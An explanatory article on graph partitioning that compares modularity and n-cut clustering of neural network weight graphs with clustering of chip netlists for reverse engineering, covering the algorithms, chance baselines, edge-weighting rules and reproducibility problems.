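# Graph partitioning of chip netlists and modularity clustering of neural network weights

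## Netlists, weight graphs and the measures used to divide them

Graph partitioning divides a network's nodes into groups, usually so that few connections run between groups. Chip designers have used it since the 1970s to split circuits that are too large to handle whole. Engineers who have to recover the design of a finished chip start with an undivided mass of components and use partitioning to look for where the original designer's parts may have begun and ended. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial neural networks, with neurons as the nodes and learned weights as the connections. If a trained network divides into parts, a person might be able to study it part by part, as an engineer reads a large circuit. Experiments have to establish whether trained networks do divide, how sharply, and whether the parts have separate functions. Work on both chips and neural networks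 relies on the same few algorithms and measures, and the scores from those measures are easy to misread.

### From a circuit to a graph

A digital chip consists mostly of gates and flip-flops. A gate is a small circuit whose output depends only on its present inputs. An AND gate, for instance, outputs 1 when all its inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A flip-flop stores one bit and updates it when a clock signal ticks. A net is a wire that carries a signal from one component to others, and a netlist lists a circuit's gates and storage elements and the nets that connect them.

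Designers rarely write netlists by hand. They describe the hardware in code, as modules that contain smaller modules, and software translates the code into gates. A module is a part of a system that does an identifiable job and depends little on how other parts work internally. A flattened netlist no longer records the designer's modules. It puts the gates of the adder and the memory controller in one list, and the wiring is the only clue to which module each gate came from.

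When a netlist is turned into a graph, each gate or flip-flop becomes a node. A net may connect more than two of them, but an edge in an ordinary graph joins exactly two nodes. *Recent Directions in Netlist Partitioning*, Alpert and Kahng's survey of the chip-design literature, describes the usual solution, the clique model. It draws an edge between every pair of components on a net and gives each edge the weight 1/(p − 1), where p is the net's number of connection points. This works well for small nets but badly for nets that join many gates. Many algorithms also ignore signal direction, so the resulting graph is undirected.

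### From a neural network to a graph

A neural network computes its output through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs fit a set of examples. In a fully connected network, or multi-layer perceptron, every neuron in a layer has a weight for every neuron in the layer before. A convolutional network, the classic design for images, has channels instead of single neurons. A channel is a map of where in the image some pattern occurs. A small grid of weights, one slice of a filter, links each channel in one layer to each channel in the next.

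Pruning makes a network sparser by setting its least useful weights, usually the smallest ones, to zero. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training so that the network cannot rely on any single one. It is normally used to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones.

The standard way to build a weight graph comes from *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021). For a fully connected network, every neuron is a node, including the input pixels and the outputs. Neurons in adjacent layers share an edge whose weight is the absolute value of the network weight between them. A connection of −0.8 counts as much as one of +0.8, on the reasoning that both make one neuron depend strongly on the other. For a convolutional network, the nodes are the channels of the hidden convolutional layers. The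 edge weight between two channels is the L1 norm of the filter slice that links them, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries (nine entries for a 3 × 3 slice).

The graph does not include biases or neurons whose weights have all been pruned. For convolutional networks, Filan and colleagues also omit the input layer and the fully connected layers at the end. Where a network uses batch normalization, which rescales channels between layers, they fold the rescaling into the edge weights. Scale needs care in general, because one can often rescale a network's weights without changing what the network computes.

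No edge in such a graph joins two neurons of the same layer, so a cluster with any edges inside it must include neurons from at least two layers. A layer is a module in the sense that an engineer can configure it separately, but *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), a precursor of the Filan study, points out that it is the opposite of a densely connected group.

### Measuring a division: n-cut

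Some notation makes the measures exact. Write Aᵢⱼ for the weight of the edge between nodes i and j, with Aᵢⱼ = 0 where there is no edge. The degree of a node is the total weight of its edges:

dᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ

The volume of a set of nodes X, written vol(X), is the sum of the degrees of its members. An edge inside X counts twice, once from each end, and an edge that leaves X counts once. W(X, Y) is the total weight of the edges between X and Y.

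The most obvious way to divide a graph is to minimize the total weight of the edges between groups. For two groups, this minimum cut is easy to compute, but von Luxburg notes in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) that it often just separates one node from the rest. Alpert and Kahng give a six-node example in which the minimum cut has weight 18 and isolates a single node. Requiring two equal halves raises the cut weight to 300, while the natural split into groups of two and four nodes has a cut weight of only 19. A good measure should therefore favor balanced groups without requiring them to be equal in size.

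The normalized cut, or n-cut, does this by dividing the weight that leaves each cluster by the volume of that cluster. For a partition into clusters X₁ to Xₖ,

n-cut = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, rest of the graph) / vol(Xᵢ)

Lower values mean better separated clusters. Cutting off a lone node now adds a term of 1, the maximum, because all of that node's weight leaves its cluster. Von Luxburg puts a factor of ½ in front of the formula. Filan and colleagues leave it out, and all values here follow their version.

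Two triangles joined by one edge make a graph with seven edges, each of weight 1 in this example. Each triangle has two corners of degree 2 and one of degree 3, so its volume is 7. One edge leaves each triangle, so with the triangles as clusters, the n-cut is 1/7 + 1/7 = 2/7, or about 0.29.

The same calculation applies to a small neural network with three layers of two neurons each. The neurons form two parallel streams, each with one neuron per layer. Each stream has two internal edges of weight 1, and four edges of weight 0.1 connect the streams. The volume of each stream is 2 × 2 + 0.4 = 4.4, so the n-cut is 0.4/4.4 + 0.4/4.4, about 0.18. If all the weights are 1 instead, each stream has a volume of 8 and the edges between the streams have a total weight of 4, so the n-cut of the same partition rises to 1.

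The n-cut is easier to interpret if we imagine cutting every edge in the middle, so that each node holds a stub for each of its edges and each stub carries the full weight of its edge. A cluster's volume is then the total weight of its stubs, and its term in the n-cut is the share of that weight on edges that leave the cluster. Filan and colleagues interpret the n-cut as a probability. If we pick one of the k clusters at random, and then one of its stubs in proportion to weight, the chance that the stub's edge leaves the cluster is the n-cut divided by k. So n-cut/k is roughly the share of edge weight that crosses cluster boundaries. It is exactly that share when all clusters have the same volume, and otherwise an average that counts every cluster equally, whatever its volume. In the two-stream network the crossing share is 0.18/2, or 9 per cent.

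Suppose someone draws k clusters of equal volume without looking at the edges. The far end of any stub then lies in the same cluster about one time in k, so a share of about (k − 1)/k of each cluster's weight leaves it. Summing over the k clusters gives an n-cut near k − 1, which is the value found for the all-equal network above, with k = 2. Filan and colleagues mostly work with k = 12, where clusters unrelated to the edges would score about 11. An n-cut of 10 at k = 12 means that 83 per cent of the weight crosses cluster boundaries, compared with the 92 per cent expected by chance.

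### Measuring a division: Q

The modularity score Q has its chance comparison built in. Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, argues that a good division has fewer edges between its groups than one would expect, which is a stronger demand than having few. Q is the share of edge weight inside clusters minus the share expected if edges were placed at random with every node keeping its degree. In the form that Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, use,

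Q = Σₛ [ lₛ/L − (dₛ/2L)² ]

where lₛ is the edge weight inside cluster s, dₛ is the cluster's volume and L is the total edge weight of the graph. The squared term follows from the stubs. A cluster holds a fraction dₛ/2L of all stubs, and if stubs pair up at random, both ends of an edge fall in that cluster with a probability of about that fraction squared. Putting the whole graph in one cluster gives Q = 0, and no partition reaches 1.

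For the two triangles, each cluster contributes 3/7 − (7/14)², and the total is 5/14, or about 0.36. The two-stream network scores 0.41 with weak cross-connections and 0 with equal weights. When all clusters have the same volume the two measures carry the same information, since the inside share is 1 − n-cut/k and the expected share is 1/k:

Q = (k − 1 − n-cut)/k

An n-cut of k − 1 therefore corresponds to a Q of zero. When clusters have unequal volumes, the two measures can rank partitions differently. Users of n-cut normally fix k beforehand and compare partitions into that many clusters. Q allows comparison of partitions with different numbers of clusters, so an algorithm can let the number vary.

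Newman ties this to a difference in purpose. Someone assigning tasks to the processors of a parallel computer knows how many groups are needed and must divide the network even if no good division exists. Community detection looks for groups more densely connected inside than a chance model predicts, and it can find that there are none. Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, consider community detection the better fit for neural networks because nobody knows the number or size of the groups in advance. Much of the work on weight graphs has nevertheless used a partitioning algorithm with a fixed k. Such an algorithm always returns clusters, so researchers must rely on the score, and whatever they compare it with, to show that the clusters are real.

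### Finding a good partition

Minimizing n-cut and maximizing Q are both NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case of either problem in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the graph's size. Practical methods therefore look for a good partition without guaranteeing the best one.

Spectral clustering, the method behind most n-cut results for neural networks, replaces the hard problem with one in linear algebra. An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The normalized version of the algorithm has four steps:

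1. Arrange the edge weights in a matrix A and the degrees along the diagonal of a matrix D. Form the graph Laplacian, L = D − A (a matrix, unrelated to the total weight L in the formula for Q), and the normalized Laplacian, D⁻¹L.
2. Compute the first k eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian, meaning those with the k smallest eigenvalues. Each has one entry per node.
3. Give every node k coordinates, namely its entries in those k eigenvectors.
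4. Group the resulting points with k-means, a simple procedure that places k centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

The reason it works lies in an identity. If f is a list with one number fᵢ for each node, then multiplying f into the Laplacian from both sides gives

fᵀLf = Σ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)²

with the sum running over all edges. The result is small when strongly connected nodes have similar numbers. Now describe a division into two clusters by a list that takes one positive value throughout the first cluster and one negative value throughout the second. Von Luxburg shows that, if the two values depend on the clusters' volumes in the right way, fᵀLf equals the n-cut multiplied by the volume of the whole graph. Finding the lowest n-cut is then the same as finding the best two-valued list. The restriction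 to two values is what makes the problem hard. Spectral clustering drops it and lets the entries be any real numbers, subject to the same conditions on balance and overall size. Mathematicians call such a step a relaxation. The relaxed problem has an exact and cheap solution, the second eigenvector of the normalized Laplacian, and k-means turns its real numbers back into clusters. For more than two clusters the argument runs the same way with k eigenvectors.

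The relaxation is exact for the two-stream network. The second eigenvector is +1 on every neuron of one stream and −1 on every neuron of the other, so it already separates the streams before k-means is applied. Its eigenvalue is 0.18, the same as the n-cut. In general, the relaxed problem allows every two-valued list and many others, so its minimum cannot exceed the true minimum. The second eigenvalue is therefore a lower bound on the n-cut of any two-way division. When all weights are equal, that eigenvalue is 1, so no way of halving the network gives an n-cut below 1, the value expected by chance.

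Von Luxburg stresses that nothing guarantees the quality of the relaxed solution. Her example is the "cockroach graph", a ladder with some of its rungs missing. The best balanced cut goes straight across the ladder and severs two edges. The unnormalized variant of spectral clustering, which balances the number of nodes in each part rather than their volumes, always cuts lengthwise through all the remaining rungs. With 400 nodes, it severs 100 edges, fifty times as many as the best cut. She attributes the method's popularity mainly to the ease of solving a standard linear-algebra problem.

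Chip designers have long favoured algorithms that start with a partition and improve it by small moves. Kernighan and Lin published the model for these in 1970. As Alpert and Kahng describe it, the algorithm starts with two equal halves and computes, for each pair of nodes on opposite sides, how much swapping them would reduce the cut. It swaps the best pair, locks both nodes, and repeats until every node is locked, accepting swaps that make the cut worse when no better one remains. It then returns to the best partition found in that pass and starts another pass from there, stopping when a pass brings no improvement. For example, suppose the two joined triangles start out wrongly divided, with each end of the bridge grouped with the other triangle. Five edges cross the cut, and swapping those two nodes reduces this to one. A later version by Fiduccia and Mattheyses moves one node at a time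 and completes a pass in time proportional to the size of the netlist.

*Fast unfolding of communities in large networks* (Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues, 2008) introduced the Louvain method, which searches for a clustering with a high Q. Each node starts as its own cluster. The algorithm visits the nodes in turn and moves each to whichever neighbouring cluster raises Q most, if any does. Once no single move raises Q, it merges each cluster into one node, adds up the edges between clusters, and repeats the procedure on the smaller graph. The number of clusters does not have to be chosen in advance. The method became popular because it is fast. Blondel and colleagues ran it on a web graph of 118 million nodes and more than a billion links.

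### Why a score needs a chance model

Fortunato and Barthélemy mention a rule of thumb that a Q above 0.3 or 0.4 usually indicates real modules, but random graphs can also exceed that threshold. Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, considered random graphs of 200 nodes in which each pair has a 2 per cent chance of a link, which makes about 400 links in all. A group of 28 or 29 nodes picked at random would contain about 8 links. Yet such a graph can typically be divided into seven groups with about 36 links inside each. That puts 63 per cent of the links inside groups, where chance predicts 14 per cent, for a Q close to 0.5. Almost all partitions of the graph are unremarkable, but there are so many that at least one nearly always has a high Q, and an optimizer searches for it.

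The chance term inside Q does not correct for this, since it gives the expected score of one fixed partition and not of the best among all of them. *Modularity and random graphs* (McDiarmid and Skerman, 2025) collects proven results about the best score. For large random graphs in which every node has exactly three edges, the maximum Q almost certainly lies between 0.667 and 0.790. A Q of about two thirds is possible because such a graph almost always contains a loop that visits every node once and uses two thirds of the edges. Cutting this loop into many long stretches, with each stretch as a cluster, leaves nearly all the loop's edges inside clusters. The expected share of edges inside clusters is close to zero because there are so many clusters.

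The maximum Q of a random graph falls as edges are added, roughly in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the average degree. Removing nine tenths of the edges at random makes the graph no more organized, but it about triples the Q that an optimizer can find, as long as the graph does not become very sparse. A pruned neural network may therefore look more modular than an unpruned one merely because it is sparser.

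Layers alone can make a network score better than chance on both n-cut and Q. In a fully connected network with four equally wide layers and identical weights, putting the first two layers in one cluster and the last two in the other leaves one third of the edge weight crossing the boundary. The n-cut is then 2/3 and Q is about 0.17, both better than chance, though the weights contain no pattern. The chance model behind Q assumes that any node may connect to any other, but most pairs in a layered network cannot connect. Consistent with this, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* reports n-cuts between 2.3 and 2.45 for 200 randomly initialized networks at k = 4, well below the k − 1 = 3 of clusters unrelated to the edges. The value k − 1 is therefore a poor baseline, though it gives a rough sense of scale.

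The remedy is to run the same search on random graphs that share the real graph's uninteresting features. Reichardt and Bornholdt, in *When are networks truly modular?*, recommend clustering a randomized version of the data with the same degrees and comparing the results. Comparing the partition with a random partition of the same graph is too weak a test, because almost any optimized partition would pass. McDiarmid and Skerman show that the expected Q of a random partition is below zero for every graph that has an edge.

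Filan and colleagues compare a trained neural network with shuffled copies of itself. They make 50 copies by randomly rearranging the weights within each layer, and cluster each one with the same algorithm they use on the original. They define a network's absolute clusterability as how low its n-cut is, and its relative clusterability as how much lower its n-cut is than those of the shuffled copies. Shuffling preserves the layers, the sparsity and the sizes of the weights, so none of these can account for a difference between the network and its copies. It does not preserve the degrees of the neurons. If training concentrates weight on a few neurons, or pruning removes the input pixels at the edge of an image, the shuffled copies lose that unevenness along with any grouping. A network with a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies therefore has some arrangement of weights that lowers the n-cut,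 but this need not be a set of distinct parts.

A chance model helps in judging a partition's score, but the clusters can be misleading even when the score is well above chance, because maximizing Q can merge small groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy place 30 groups of five nodes in a ring, connect every node to all others in its group, and join neighbouring groups by a single link. The obvious partition into 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging the groups in pairs scores 0.888, so a perfect optimizer would return the wrong partition. Good, de Montjoye and Clauset (2009), in *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts*, trace this to the chance term: merging two clusters raises Q whenever the weight between them exceeds the product of their volumes divided by the volume of the whole graph. Each group in the ring has volume 22 and the whole graph has volume 660, so the expected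 weight between two groups is 0.73. The single link between neighbouring groups has weight 1, so merging them raises Q.

The larger the graph, the larger the groups that maximizing modularity can merge. Fortunato and Barthélemy show that groups with the fewest possible outside links are at risk if they have fewer than √(L/2) internal links, where L is the number of links in the graph. In a graph with a million links, that threshold is about 700, large enough to include a small circuit module. But the limit depends on how the outside links are arranged. Good and colleagues show that it vanishes if each group in the ring spreads the same outside weight evenly over all the other groups. An unpruned weight graph, where nearly every neuron connects weakly to every neuron in the next layer, is probably closer to that case, while a sparse netlist is probably closer to the ring.

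Many different partitions can also score almost equally well. In a graph with 20 natural groups of similar size, merging two of them lowers Q by at most 0.005, and there are at least 2¹⁹ (more than half a million) ways to combine the groups. Good and colleagues found that high-scoring partitions of three real metabolic networks differed in the composition of the largest modules, and they expect other methods to behave similarly. McDiarmid and Skerman add that deleting a single edge can change the best partition while barely changing the maximum Q. Because the score is more stable than the partition, one run of an algorithm can support a claim that a network is clusterable to some degree, but a claim that particular neurons belong together needs repeated runs that agree.

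### Connections and jobs

The word "module" has two senses in this literature. In network science, it means a group of nodes that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. In engineering and ordinary speech, it means a part with its own function. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* quotes a dictionary definition of the second kind, in which each module performs a specified function and could be replaced by a similar module, and acknowledges that the layers of a network do not meet it. "Cluster" is therefore the safer word for whatever a partitioning algorithm returns.

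Groups found from a graph's connections often match real divisions in the system it represents. In a well-known test case, Newman's algorithm divided the friendship graph of a university karate club exactly as the club later split in a dispute. The measures don't guarantee such a match, because a weight graph contains no information about the data a network processes or about which neurons are active when. If the two streams of the miniature network received copies of the same image and computed the same thing, with no weights between them, the n-cut would be zero even though both streams did the same job. Conversely, a group of neurons might do something quite specific, such as detecting a curve, while receiving input from and sending output to most of the network. Nearly all its weight would then cross any boundary drawn around it.

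Chips have the same gap. Alpert and Kahng remark that the blocks in a designer's code need not correspond to a good division of the physical layout, which is one reason design tools flatten a netlist and partition it afresh. But people designed a chip's original modules, and where a record of them survives, a researcher can compare the clusters with it gate by gate. A trained network has no designed modules to compare against, so a researcher has to intervene to find out whether a cluster does a separate job. In a lesion test, for example, the researcher switches off a group of neurons and measures what the network can no longer do.

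## Dividing chip netlists where connections are sparse

Engineers who want to understand a recovered netlist often start by partitioning it. In *CRESS*, Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) describe a common approach in which engineers cluster the netlist graph into modules, then compare those modules with a library of known ones. Many clustering methods rely on the assumption that gates are more densely connected within a functional block (a large module, such as a multiplier or a memory controller) than between blocks. Johanna Baehr summarized this assumption at a 2019 chip-design conference as "Submodules are more interconnected."

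Dense internal wiring is a better clue to large blocks than to small ones. A textbook multiplier for two 32-bit numbers has almost 6,000 gates, but only 128 nets cross its boundary: 64 for the inputs and 64 for the product. The simplest 32-bit adder, a chain of one-bit adders with five gates each, has 127 internal nets and 98 that cross its boundary. A 32-bit register, a row of flip-flops that stores one number, has no internal wiring except the clock and control signals that its flip-flops share. Engineers usually look for registers by other means, such as finding flip-flops with similar surroundings.

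Azriel, Speith and colleagues (2021) write in *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods in IC Reverse Engineering* that density-based methods usually perform well and need little preparation. But these methods are accurate only if dense regions of the graph correspond to functional groups, and the survey calls that correlation "yet to be proven".

### Clustering by n-cut and modularity

In 2016, Couch and colleagues applied the assumption directly with an algorithm that approximates the partition with the lowest n-cut. According to Azriel and colleagues, the n-cut approach uses no functional information, so it treats an AND gate and an XOR gate as interchangeable nodes and depends only on which gates connect to which.

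Werner and colleagues put some engineering knowledge back in. Their target, in *Reverse Engineering of Cryptographic Cores by Structural Interpretation through Graph Analysis* (2018), was the part of a chip that encrypts data. They used the Louvain method to search for a partition with a high Q. According to Azriel and colleagues, they based the edge weights on three properties:

- the type of signal: clock, reset, enable, select or other
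- the signal distance
- the edge's betweenness, which rises with the number of shortest paths that run through it

Betweenness helps because an edge that joins two otherwise separate regions carries every shortest path between them. An engineer can treat such an edge as a likely boundary even if its signal looks ordinary.

The method also has a parameter, γ, that controls the size and number of clusters. Such a parameter usually multiplies the chance term in Q. In the previous section's ring of 30 five-node groups, neighbours merge because the one link between them exceeds the 0.73 expected by chance. A γ above about 1.36 raises the expected value past 1, which keeps the groups apart.

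This flexibility makes the results harder to interpret. Werner and colleagues adapted γ for each case study and combined the clustering with visual inspection of the graph. An analyst who knows roughly what an encryption core looks like can adjust γ until one appears. On an unfamiliar chip, the analyst has no such guide for choosing among the different sets of blocks that different values of γ produce.

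Weber and colleagues (2022) studied graph clustering algorithms on netlists and the metrics for scoring them. The metrics need study because a partition can be wrong in opposite ways. If an algorithm cuts every block into ten pieces, no cluster mixes gates from different blocks, but no block stays whole. Returning the entire chip as one cluster keeps every block whole but fails to separate them. A metric that penalizes only one of these errors will give a perfect score to a useless partition that makes the other.

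### Matching clusters to a block diagram

The best-known results come from Burcin Cakir and Sharad Malik, who wanted to help find malicious circuitry that someone in the supply chain had added to a chip. In *Reverse Engineering Digital ICs through Geometric Embedding of Circuit Graphs* (2018), they assumed that the engineer has a reference design with labelled blocks and wants to find the same blocks in an untrusted netlist. They computed coordinates for every wire in both circuits and used them to pair nodes of one design with nodes of the other, a step called bipartite matching. They then transferred the labels from the reference to the untrusted circuit.

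A complete reference design is a lot to ask for. The follow-up, *Revealing Cluster Hierarchy in Gate-level ICs* (2019), needs only a block diagram that gives the relative sizes of the blocks. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute a geometric embedding of the netlist, which gives each node a position in space.
2. Run a clustering algorithm on those positions to divide the circuit into parts.
3. Map each part to a block in the diagram.

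The embedding converts information about how nodes are wired into distances between them. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on hardware reverse engineering, that the embedding comes from an eigenvalue decomposition of the adjacency matrix A, which contains the edge weights. In an eigenvector of A, each node's value is proportional to the weighted sum of its neighbours' values, so nodes that share many neighbours tend to have similar values.

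The previous section's example of two triangles joined by one edge shows how this works. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is positive on all six nodes, so it does not separate the triangles. The eigenvector with the next largest eigenvalue has the values 1, 1 and 0.73 on one triangle and −1, −1 and −0.73 on the other. The nodes at the two ends of the joining edge have the values 0.73 and −0.73, so they lie slightly closer together than other pairs of nodes from opposite triangles. A clustering algorithm can recover both triangles from these coordinates alone.

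This is close to spectral clustering with the graph Laplacian, L = D − A. If every node has the same degree, A and L have the same eigenvectors, and the largest eigenvalues of A correspond to the smallest of L. Degrees in a netlist vary, so the embeddings can differ, especially around gates with many connections.

Sizes help with the final mapping of clusters to blocks. If the diagram shows one block with half the gates and several small ones, the large block is the obvious candidate for a cluster with half the gates. But sizes alone cannot distinguish two blocks of the same size.

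Cakir and Malik tested the 2019 method on designs of various sizes, including OpenSPARC T1, an open-source multi-core processor. The method matched over 90 per cent of gates to their corresponding blocks. The 2018 method, tested on designs that also included OpenSPARC T1, exceeded 90 per cent too, but it used much more detailed information about the expected circuit.

The figure is good evidence that large designed blocks can be detected from the wiring. It is more direct evidence than a low n-cut or a high Q because it compares the clusters with blocks that people designed. A partitioning algorithm can find a high Q even in a random graph, but without a link between wiring and design, its clusters would match the designed blocks only by chance.

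The method may not recover 90 per cent of an unknown chip, because here the engineer has a block diagram showing which blocks to look for and how large they should be. Without a diagram, the engineer would have to decide how many blocks there are and whether a given cluster is one block, half a block or two blocks.

The percentage is also calculated over gates, so large blocks affect it more than small ones. A method that assigns every gate to one block scores 60 per cent if that block holds 60 per cent of the chip's gates, and a method that misplaces an entire controller can still score 95 per cent if the controller holds 5 per cent. For this reason, Azriel and colleagues warn that success criteria based on gate counts may be deceiving. Regular structures such as arithmetic units and register files can make up most of a chip and are comparatively easy to find. The control logic is a small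 share of the gates but probably contains more information about what the chip does.

The remaining gates also matter to someone looking for malicious circuitry. In a netlist of 500,000 gates, 10 per cent is 50,000 gates, more than enough to hide a small addition. A correct match establishes only which block a gate belongs to, so the engineer still has to work out what the block computes and whether anything in it should not be there. Cakir and Malik present the partitions as a way to make that later analysis much simpler than analysing the full chip.

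### How a net becomes edges

All these methods have to turn nets into edges before clustering. Under the clique model, a net with four pins (connection points) becomes six edges, one for each pair of pins. With the usual weight of 1/(p − 1), where p is the number of pins, each edge weighs 1/3. The three edges at each pin add up to 1, so a net of any size adds 1 to the degree of each gate it touches.

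The conversion distorts the cut. If a boundary separates one pin of the four-pin net from the other three, it cuts three edges with a total weight of 1. If it separates the pins two and two, it cuts four edges with a total weight of 4/3, although only one net crosses the boundary in both cases. With equal edge weights, each edge would have to weigh 1/3 for the first cut to total 1, but 1/4 for the second. Ihler, Wagner and Wagner proved in 1993 that no perfect weighting exists for the clique model.

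Engineers have therefore proposed several imperfect weightings, and the choice among them can decide where a gate is placed. Suppose a gate has one two-pin net to a gate in block A and one ten-pin net whose other nine pins are all in block B. If each pair of pins on a p-pin net gets a weight of 1/(p − 1), the gate's connections to A and B both total 1. With weights of 2/p, the total is 1 for A and 1.8 for B. With weights of 4/(p(p − 1)), it is 2 for A and 0.4 for B. A method that places the gate with its strongest connections would put it in B under the second rule and in A under the third.

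In *Finding Placement-Relevant Clusters With Fast Modularity-Based Clustering* (2019), Fogaça, Kahng and colleagues measured the effect on whole circuits. They ran the Louvain method with four weighting rules on four open-source designs of 42,000 to 372,000 gates. They also tried each rule with extra weight on edges near the chip's input and output pins.

They wanted clusters whose gates end up close together on the finished chip, so they compared the clusters with an actual layout. They scored them with the Davies–Bouldin index, which divides the combined spread of each pair of clusters by the distance between their centres, then averages the highest value for each cluster. Lower scores are better, and the index becomes very large if two clusters have nearly the same centre.

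| Weight of each edge | Total weight of a 100-pin net, relative to a two-pin net | Average index | Average index with extra weight near inputs and outputs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2/p | 99 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1/(p − 1) | 50 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2/p^1.5 | 14 | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| 4/(p(p − 1)) | 1 | 32.6 | 29.9 |

The index depended heavily on the rule that produced the edges. On the largest design, a processor system called leon3mp, it was 1.1 with the best rule and 68 with the worst. Without the extra weight near inputs and outputs, the average index rose steadily as the rules gave less relative weight to large nets. Adding that weight changed the order of the rules, and four circuits are too few to establish a general law. Still, the results show that a clustering result is hard to interpret without knowing which rule produced the edges.

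### Placement engineers and reverse engineers

Fogaça and colleagues used clustering to predict early which gates will stay together through the physical design process. The predictions are meant to help a placement engineer, who decides where each gate goes on the silicon, spot congestion or timing problems before running slow placement software. The engineer usually knows what the modules are, so the goal was not to recover a lost design.

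Modularity did well by that standard. Fogaça and colleagues compared Louvain with hMetis, an established chip-design tool that minimizes the number of nets cut. Louvain's index averaged 1.81, and the best single hMetis setting averaged 2.22. When hMetis could use its best setting for each design, each method won on two of the four designs. Louvain was also faster, taking 73 seconds on leon3mp compared with 303 for the quickest hMetis run. Its main practical advantage was that it didn't require anyone to choose the number of clusters or how equal their sizes should be, and hMetis's results varied widely with those choices.

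A partition that is excellent for placement could be wrong for reverse engineering. For example, a debugging module might read signals from every part of a chip. A placement engineer would accept splitting the module to put each piece close to the signals it reads, because that keeps wires short. A reverse engineer would want to recover the module as one unit, even if its gates are scattered across the chip.

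Placement engineers may also impose requirements unrelated to function. The clustering method in *Swarm*, by Sotiriou, Goudroumanis and colleagues, produces clusters of balanced area and tries not to split timing-critical paths or nets with many connections. A chip's original modules may differ in area, and a critical path may run through several of them.

The right way to divide a netlist for placement can change even when the design stays the same. When Fogaça and colleagues made the chip outline twice as long as it was wide, the index rose by an average of 44 per cent for Louvain and 27 per cent for hMetis. Some increase was to be expected, since the index depends on distances. But the new shape also led the design software to insert different buffers (gates that strengthen a signal) and restructure some of the logic, so the netlist changed even though the designer's modules stayed the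 same.

The weighting rules that best predict placement are therefore not necessarily the best for recovering modules. A rule that gives large nets a lot of weight may predict placement well because gates on the same net often need to be close together, but it could make modules harder to recover if the largest nets run through the whole chip.

Layout can still help a reverse engineer who has photographed the chip and knows where every gate is. Designers often place related gates close together because they have to keep wires short and signals fast. Karadağ and colleagues describe a method by Hong and colleagues that partitions the netlist by feeding these positions into a graph neural network, a learned model that operates on graphs.

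### Clocks, shared logic and errors

Clock and reset nets are the most obvious exceptions to the density assumption, since they reach nearly every block. A clock net with 10,000 pins becomes about 50 million edges under the clique model. Each edge has a tiny weight, but their weights add up to 5,000. If half the pins are in each of two blocks, the edges between the blocks weigh as much as about 2,500 ordinary two-pin nets.

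A flip-flop with a data input, a data output, a clock and a reset is on four nets, and each adds 1 to its degree. Half its edge weight therefore comes from the clock and reset, which it shares with flip-flops all over the chip. These shared edges pull flip-flops towards one another and away from the logic they serve.

Engineers can delete clock and reset nets or give them less weight, as Werner and colleagues did by taking signal type into account, but they first have to identify those nets correctly. Removing every net above a certain size is risky because a large enable signal may be one of the few nets connecting a register's flip-flops. A size cutoff also misses some misleading connections, such as those in scan chains. Azriel and colleagues explain that most modern chips contain these chains, which link the flip-flops into long shift registers so that the manufacturer can test the chip.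 Each link may involve only a few pins, and the links need not follow the boundaries of functional blocks.

Synthesis, the step in which software turns the designer's code into gates, creates a different problem. If two modules both test whether the same number is zero, the software may build the test once and share it between them, so the shared gates have no single correct block. More generally, the software can simplify logic across a module boundary until the boundary no longer exists in the gates. Karadağ and colleagues criticize evaluations that avoid this difficulty by using netlists without such merging. A high score on such a netlist shows that a method can find boundaries the software left intact.

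Netlists recovered from real chips also contain errors. Engineers recover a netlist by removing the chip's layers, photographing each under an electron microscope and tracing the wires with software. Dust can hide a connection, and uneven etching can destroy part of a layer or leave residue that distorts the image. A missed connection removes edges from the graph, while a false one can join two nets, which under the clique model links every gate on one to every gate on the other. Density-based clustering may tolerate a few missing wires, since a large block has thousands, but a false connection between a local net and the clock would be more serious.

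According to Karadağ and colleagues, almost all published netlist algorithms nevertheless assume an error-free netlist. They found other idealized assumptions at later stages. Some methods for identifying modules start from a perfect partition, which the clustering methods struggle to provide. Some methods for finding control logic expect it to form a small, separate feedback loop. In real designs, feedback often ties control and data processing into one large component. The survey recommends testing algorithms on complex netlists produced with different synthesis settings, with realistic errors added.

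### Which results can others reproduce?

The methods are also hard to compare. Karadağ and colleagues found that papers use incomparable benchmarks, private datasets, and metrics that cannot be carried over from one method to another. If one paper reports 90 per cent and another 80, the difference may reflect different circuits or different ways of counting. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces the field from manual analysis through graph theory to machine learning, and examines how researchers evaluate their methods.

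Karadağ and colleagues then tried to reproduce published results. Of the 187 papers in their survey, which also covers imaging and programmable chips, 31 reported public artifacts such as code or data. Two of those papers shared an artifact, which left 30 to examine. Of these, 24 were fully available and one was partly available. Two research assistants spent at least six hours, and often much longer, on each artifact before giving up on it. They reproduced the key results of seven papers, or 4 per cent of the 187 surveyed.

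Only 18 papers had an available artifact, an executable tool and testable results, and the success rate among them was 39 per cent. All 20 of the available tools ran, though 14 needed adjustments. Most failures came from missing evaluation material, such as the netlists or labelled data behind the published scores. The assistants also worked without contacting the original researchers. The exercise shows that outsiders cannot check most of this literature, but it does not show that the results are false.

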